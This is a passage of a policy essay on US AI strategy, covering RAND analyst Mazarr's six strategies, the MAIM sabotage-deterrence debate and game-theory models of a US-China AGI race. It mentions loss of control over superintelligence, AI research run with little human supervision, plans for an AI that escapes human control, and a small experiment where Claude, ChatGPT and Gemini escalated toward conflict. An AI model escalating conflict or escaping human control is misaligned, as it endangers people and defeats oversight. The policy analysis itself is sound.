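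Still, one of his five objectives is to prevent any major rival from gaining a monopoly or "a lasting, dominant advantage" in a critical field. He evidently thinks that such an advantage is possible, or at least worth guarding against. The proposal is also slightly at odds with his social theory. He prefers breakthroughs that can spread without massive changes to institutions, which would spare the United States much of the adaptation he considers decisive for AI.

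### Six strategies

Mazarr and Agachi had dealt with AI more directly two months earlier. They surveyed existing AI strategies, explained the main difficulties of writing one for the United States, and described six archetypal strategies, each a simplified model of what the country might prioritize. They included AGI and superintelligence among the possibilities a strategy has to cover.

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a ChatGPT-written summary from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, lists nine difficulties. The government has to choose lasting objectives and plan for AI that might stall or improve explosively. It has to look beyond technology and influence the private companies that control most AI development. It must take radical futures seriously while relying on a bureaucracy that is often slow and understaffed. AI will interact with advances in fields such as biotechnology and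 robotics, and will disturb alliances. Americans also have to decide what sort of society they want. The summary describes the six strategies as follows.

| Strategy | Theory of success | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve responsible technology leadership | Leading in models, chips and computing power supports every other strategy | Private capital proves unreliable, or open models erode the lead |
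| Speed up diffusion at home | Countries gain more from using a technology widely than from inventing it | Disrupted jobs and hesitant bureaucracies slow adoption |
| Lead global AI networks | Countries that rely on American chips and cloud services will follow American standards | Other countries resist, or buy subsidised Chinese systems |
| Ensure safety at home | People adopt models they trust, and the country avoids catastrophes | Innovation slows while other countries ignore the rules |
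| Share the benefits among Americans | Better jobs, health care and education preserve public trust | Inequality and distrust grow anyway |
| Share the benefits with the world | Helping other countries wins support and reduces instability | Money runs short, or China offers better partnerships |

None of the six strategies is sufficient alone. Mazarr and Agachi finish with several "no-regret" steps that could be the foundation of a fuller strategy. The ChatGPT summary does not list these steps separately, but its general recommendations to policymakers include a permanent national centre for AI strategy, safety institutions that can respond to incidents, retraining for workers and infrastructure partnerships with allies. All four would be useful under several of the strategies, though a safety institution with strong enforcement powers would be harder to justify to someone who thought the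 country was in a sprint.

### If a decisive lead is possible

The possibility of an intelligence explosion makes the first strategy much more important, because a country that fell behind in models and computing power might have no later chance to benefit from its better schools or more trusted government. The safety strategy still matters too, even though it takes time. Sytsma's simulations leave out loss of control, but a real government would have to consider it, because a country would gain nothing from building a superintelligence it could not control.

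Diffusion at home still has some value, because a country that uses AI widely earns money to buy more chips. In Sytsma's simulations, this route rarely produced an extreme lead by itself. Of the 2,024 extreme cases, 80 came from reinvesting income in hardware and two from the feedback between use and technology alone. But diffusion is attractive as insurance, because it would benefit the country if progress turned out to be slower.

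The two international strategies are harder to combine with a decisive lead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author Feldman explain in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that strategies that put frontier innovation first assume breakthroughs compound and are hard to copy, while those that spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. The White House's account of K3 illustrates the risk, because chips in Thailand allegedly ended up training a Chinese model. The United States could reduce this risk by selling access to AI through data centres it supervises, and it could share medicines or weather forecasts without sharing the models behind them.

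If the contest lasted only a few years, sharing the benefits among Americans would be the strategy that did least to decide it. That strategy is also the closest to Mazarr's social argument, so a decisive lead would damage his case. He could reply that the lead depends on data centres and spending that the public has to tolerate, but tolerating them for a few years is much less than the social renewal he has in mind.

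Governments don't have to commit permanently to one strategy. Sytsma advises them to watch how fast AI is spreading, how much countries are investing in hardware and how much developers learn from its use, and to prepare their responses before a gap opens. A government following this advice would have to notice when its assumptions had failed and change course within months. Few governments can do that, and those that can probably have the capacity for learning and adapting that Mazarr considers central to his theory.

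## Mazarr's cautions about an AI arms race

A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead may cut corners to get there first, or attack the rival's AI programme. Mazarr has written about the danger of such a conflict, alone and with colleagues. His position is easy to misread because people use the word "race" to mean three different things.

In ordinary competition, two countries each try to build good AI and use it well, and both can gain. Ding rejects the picture of AI competition as a sprint, which has a finish line, usually AGI or superintelligence. In an arms race, each country builds up faster because it fears the other's build-up. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, trace arms races to the security dilemma, in which a country that makes itself safer often threatens others without meaning to, especially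 if nobody can tell its defensive capabilities from its offensive ones. An arms race doesn't need a finish line, and the Cold War nuclear build-up never had one. But people who believe in a finish line have more to fear, because they expect the loser to get no second chance.

Mazarr does not object to ordinary competition. He and Agachi expect AI to become "a potent new sorting mechanism in geopolitics", and they want the United States to fare well. But he doubts that the AI race has an endpoint, and he wants to prevent an arms race.

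In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give two American examples of sprint language: a government commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

### The case for mutual assured AI malfunction

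*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a way to stop anyone from winning the sprint. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want to keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, keep the United States competitive, and deter any country from seeking sole dominance. They call the deterrent mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

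They argue that if a country built a superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether or not it kept control. A country in control might overwhelm them as the conquistadors did the Aztecs, while a loss of control would put everyone's survival at risk. Rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded, using anything from covert interference to physical attack. Every government could foresee this, so none would dare to make an open bid for dominance.

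Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the proposal six months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They see the dangerous step as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with no human involvement. They consider it the most plausible path to dominance, and also a plausible way to lose control, because people would supervise very little of the work. They think governments would want to sabotage such a project with or without a written doctrine, and that MAIM would make that impulse less dangerous by adding graded responses, regular talks about what each side will not tolerate, and inspections of data centres. MAIM would need to last only until states could reach a verifiable agreement.

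### The nuclear comparison

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr replied to MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which RAND published on 13 March 2025. Mazarr later restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and added some of his own. He called MAIM "compelling" and said that it had started a necessary debate, but he thinks it would make war more likely.

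In his later essay, Mazarr contrasts MAIM with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear balance of the Cold War. Under MAD, each superpower had enough weapons to retaliate even after a surprise attack, so neither could gain by striking first. He says MAIM inverts this logic because it depends on a constant readiness to strike first. He concedes that both superpowers toyed with first-strike weapons, but he thinks their leaders always understood that using nuclear weapons on a large scale would be futile.

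Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the difference. They call the parallel with MAD a teaching device, and say that MAIM works by preemption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This makes their position clearer but much less reassuring, because the long nuclear peace is evidence for deterrence by retaliation, and little evidence for a system in which countries attack each other's laboratories preemptively. Iran is also a discouraging example, because the United States had to carry out its threat, and did so against a country that could not strike the American homeland as China could.

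Wildeford and Delaney raise a related problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja describe them as doubting that states could reliably retaliate or identify an attacker. The defenders reply that preemption requires neither, since fear of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody ever learns who was responsible. That may be true of the threat, but after an actual attack, a government that didn't know who was responsible could punish the wrong country.

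### Knowing when to act

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubted that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A government could therefore miss the advance that gives its rival dominance, or mistake normal work for a threat and sabotage it, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes.

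The defenders have proposed a threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* notes that the original paper did not define its red line precisely, but quotes Hendrycks as later giving the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects this to take months and to be detectable from outside. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a red line can be useful without being exact. For example, American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid.

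But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, whereas AI research can become automated gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of this. A laboratory where people still approve each experiment could have the same buildings, chips and electricity use as one where they have stopped. Inspectors inside the laboratory might tell the difference, but a rival's spies would often have to guess. The RAND objection is therefore strongest in the early years of MAIM, before there are any inspections.

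### Whether the threat would work

The RAND authors found the threat of sabotage hard to believe. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it, so the threat would give the racing country a reason to go faster.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading AI projects are easy to disrupt. The data centres are enormous and hard to hide, security at most companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best hardware are fragile. The two sides are partly discussing different tasks, since destroying a rival's entire AI industry would mean a major war, while delaying one project for a few months might not. But if sabotage only delayed a project, the attacker would have to keep doing it, and the victim would learn from each attack how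 to defend itself.

Rehman and colleagues also argued that even a believable threat might fail. They wrote that a government would face "essentially the same costs" whether it stopped its programme or suffered an attack, since it would lose the programme either way. If so, it might as well continue, because it would have some chance of finishing before anyone stopped it.

This objection is clever, but it assumes that a government must choose between its whole AI programme and nothing. MAIM's defenders would have governments threaten only the riskiest methods, above all recursion. A government that complied would still have something to lose, because it could keep developing AI in slower ways and sell the results. They also say that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival. A country that kept racing would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and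 its refusal of every demand for transparency would reveal its intentions. Their reply fails if the slower methods also lead to dominance, perhaps a year or two later.

### The danger of escalation

Mazarr's most serious objection to MAIM is that it would leave both countries permanently ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. The 2025 commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other's laboratories with near-paranoia. It also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

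Hendrycks and Khoja reply that trying to dominate the world with superintelligence is also unilateral and coercive, and that stopping it is self-defence. They say the critics' complaints are about the race to superintelligence, which would cause suspicion and miscalculation even without MAIM. Intelligence agencies do not need a doctrine to spy on foreign laboratories or prepare attacks on them.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger would not disappear if everyone stopped discussing MAIM, but a declared doctrine could increase it. Officials would have to prepare attacks that they might otherwise have avoided, and Hendrycks and Khoja want international norms to become more accepting of such attacks. The victim of a minor act of sabotage would also struggle to know whether it was a warning or the start of something larger.

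Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see merit on both sides. They argue that mutual deterrence would slow both countries down, while a race speeds them up. But if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, and the balance would be dangerously unstable. This instability is a problem for MAIM and also for Mazarr, because he wants the United States to make its AI much harder to attack.

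### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium and presents it as a tentative idea. He bases it on a different forecast, in which superintelligence emerges unevenly, through "a thousand incremental steps", and over a longer period than some people predict. A country might have superhuman AI in one field and ordinary AI in another, and would still need years to test discoveries and manufacture products. Neither country could therefore gain complete dominance at a single moment. He worries more about a series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist making a pathogen, an attack on critical infrastructure or an AI model causing harm by itself.

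His strategy has four elements. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and could cooperate against risks both fear, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and on accidents and misuse. It would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would prepare its whole society for disruption, with better cybersecurity, disaster recovery, training, and work on AI alignment and control. It would also disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, so that no one could expect to disable it in a first strike or avoid retaliation.

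Mazarr's former co-author takes a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which also calls for more resilient AI systems and draws on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry.

The security dilemma also applies to data centres, because a hidden and well-defended one is equally useful to a country that wants to survive an attack and to one that wants to build superintelligence undisturbed. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protection so heavy that others see it as a drastic escalation. The promises and transparency Mazarr proposes could reduce that suspicion, but they conflict with concealment, and he does not explain how much of each he wants.

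His forecast matters even more, because if progress is gradual, a country can discover that it is behind and adjust, and threatening war over each advance would be reckless. If an intelligence explosion is possible, resilience might not be enough. Better cybersecurity and disaster planning would help against hackers and terrorists, but probably not much against a superintelligence that nobody controlled. MAIM at least tries to prevent anyone from building one. Mazarr allows that mistaken beliefs about a sudden shift could be as dangerous as a real one, and he describes reassurance and resilience as shock absorbers. He thinks Chinese experts currently see the competition as gradual, which fits the view of Rendall and colleagues.

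### Steadying the wider rivalry

Mazarr takes the same approach in his work on the wider rivalry. For *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025) commissioned American, Chinese and other experts to look for ways to stabilize the rivalry over Taiwan, the South China Sea, and science and technology. Mazarr and his co-authors see conflicting interests in the rivalry, not a misunderstanding, and describe Chinese behaviour that they call predatory. They say that stability and "calculated firmness" belong to the same strategy. But they want the United States to reject absolute victory as an aim and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party.

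RAND announced *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) in a newsletter on 16 October 2025. The Wire's *The Many Blunders of Trump's China Policy* reported that RAND withdrew it within a couple of days. RAND's page for the report lists it as "withdrawn for further review" and gives no other reason. Its proposals are therefore best read as its three authors' views in 2025, not as current RAND research.

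Several of the proposals concern AI. Each country could warn that direct interference with its laboratories, data centres or chip factories would bring an immediate and proportional response. This is almost the reverse of MAIM, since it would use deterrence to protect AI projects from sabotage. The authors also suggest limiting AI-enabled cyber operations in peacetime and formalising the understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI will not command nuclear weapons. They want more talks between the two governments, which had held only one major dialogue on AI. Their more ambitious ideas include joint plans for responding if an AI system escapes human control.

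Communication matters because crises will happen even in a stable rivalry. In *U.S.–China Relations in the Tank*, Mazarr argues that American policymakers are badly prepared for them, and draws six principles of crisis management from the Cold War. AI could make crises harder to manage. For *AI as Strategist* (2026), Mazarr had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in strategic scenarios. Even models that recognised the danger could get drawn into moves and countermoves that escalated towards conflict. He fears that leaders who relied on such models would become onlookers, because intervening would mean falling behind an opponent acting at machine speed. He calls this evidence anecdotal because he ran only a few scenarios. It is still a useful warning for his own strategy, since two countries could reach this point gradually, without either having superintelligence.

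### Would restraint hand China the lead?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose limits on a technology that could greatly increase a state's power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that Americans cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities Amodei has in mind, how large the lead would be, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination.

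This objection applies less to Mazarr than to people who want to slow AI down. He wants the United States to keep investing, and a promise not to attack Chinese data centres would not delay American models. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) similarly argues that the United States can have a security interest in AI safety without trusting China or slowing its own development.

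Even slowing down might do less harm than critics fear. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that these critics misread China's capabilities. His title recalls the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The large American advantage in computing power supports his argument, but Chinese models are only months behind, so a long pause would be riskier than a short one.

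Mazarr's kind of restraint also has drawbacks. Limits on AI-enabled cyber operations would require the United States to give up a real strength, and would be hard to verify. A promise not to attack would be hardest to keep if China came close to a decisive lead. Mazarr's answer is to avoid that position by keeping up with China. But if each country feels safe only when it is level or slightly ahead, both may keep building faster.

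### What the game theory adds

Abraham and colleagues use a simple game to show how this could happen. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and that country benefits more than the other. Acceleration improves a country's chance of developing AGI but makes the resulting AGI more dangerous.

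An example with invented numbers illustrates the trap. Suppose that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 4, that a country always wins if only it accelerates, and that each otherwise has an even chance. Suppose also that a riskier AGI lowers each country's result by 2. Each cell lists the American result first.

| | China stays at baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US stays at baseline** | 7, 7 | 2, 8 |
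| **US accelerates** | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

The United States and China each do better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 7 by staying at baseline. If the harm from riskier AGI were 4 for each country, a country that accelerated alone would get only 6, so both would be willing to stay at baseline as long as they trusted each other to do so. But if either expected the other to accelerate, it would still do better by accelerating too. This matches the paper's general finding that greater perceived risk makes cooperation more stable but does not guarantee it.

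The value of being first matters as much as the risk. If being first were worth 8 and being second 6, cooperation could hold even if the risk subtracted only 2, because a country that accelerated alone would again get 6 instead of 7. Mazarr's gradual forecast implies a smaller gap between first and second, while Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous change. If Mazarr is right and both governments believe him, the trap that Abraham and colleagues describe is easier to escape.

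*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the two countries would keep the promise Mazarr proposes not to sabotage each other. In Root's one-shot game, they would grow most by cooperating, but both choose sabotage. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike all make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds growing dangers to everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. This supports Mazarr's view that promises alone will not be enough, and his proposal to begin with dangers that both countries fear. Resilience could also help by reducing what either side would gain from sabotage.

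Shared danger may not be enough, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a country strikes first only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage if it fails and I is a fixed cost. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must exceed 102 when the strike has an even chance of success, and 910 when the chance is one in ten. Secure retaliatory forces keep π low, so they make an attack very unattractive.

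In that paper's model of the AGI race, D drops out of each country's decision because a country that waits does not reduce the chance of catastrophe if its rival goes ahead anyway. Even a terrible expected disaster therefore does not make either country hold back. Mazarr's secure retaliation could restore the logic of nuclear deterrence for a country thinking of using AI to attack, but it would not give that country a reason to stop building more dangerous AI. That would require the cooperation on loss of control that Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain proposed, which they put among the ideas that would have to wait until relations improved.
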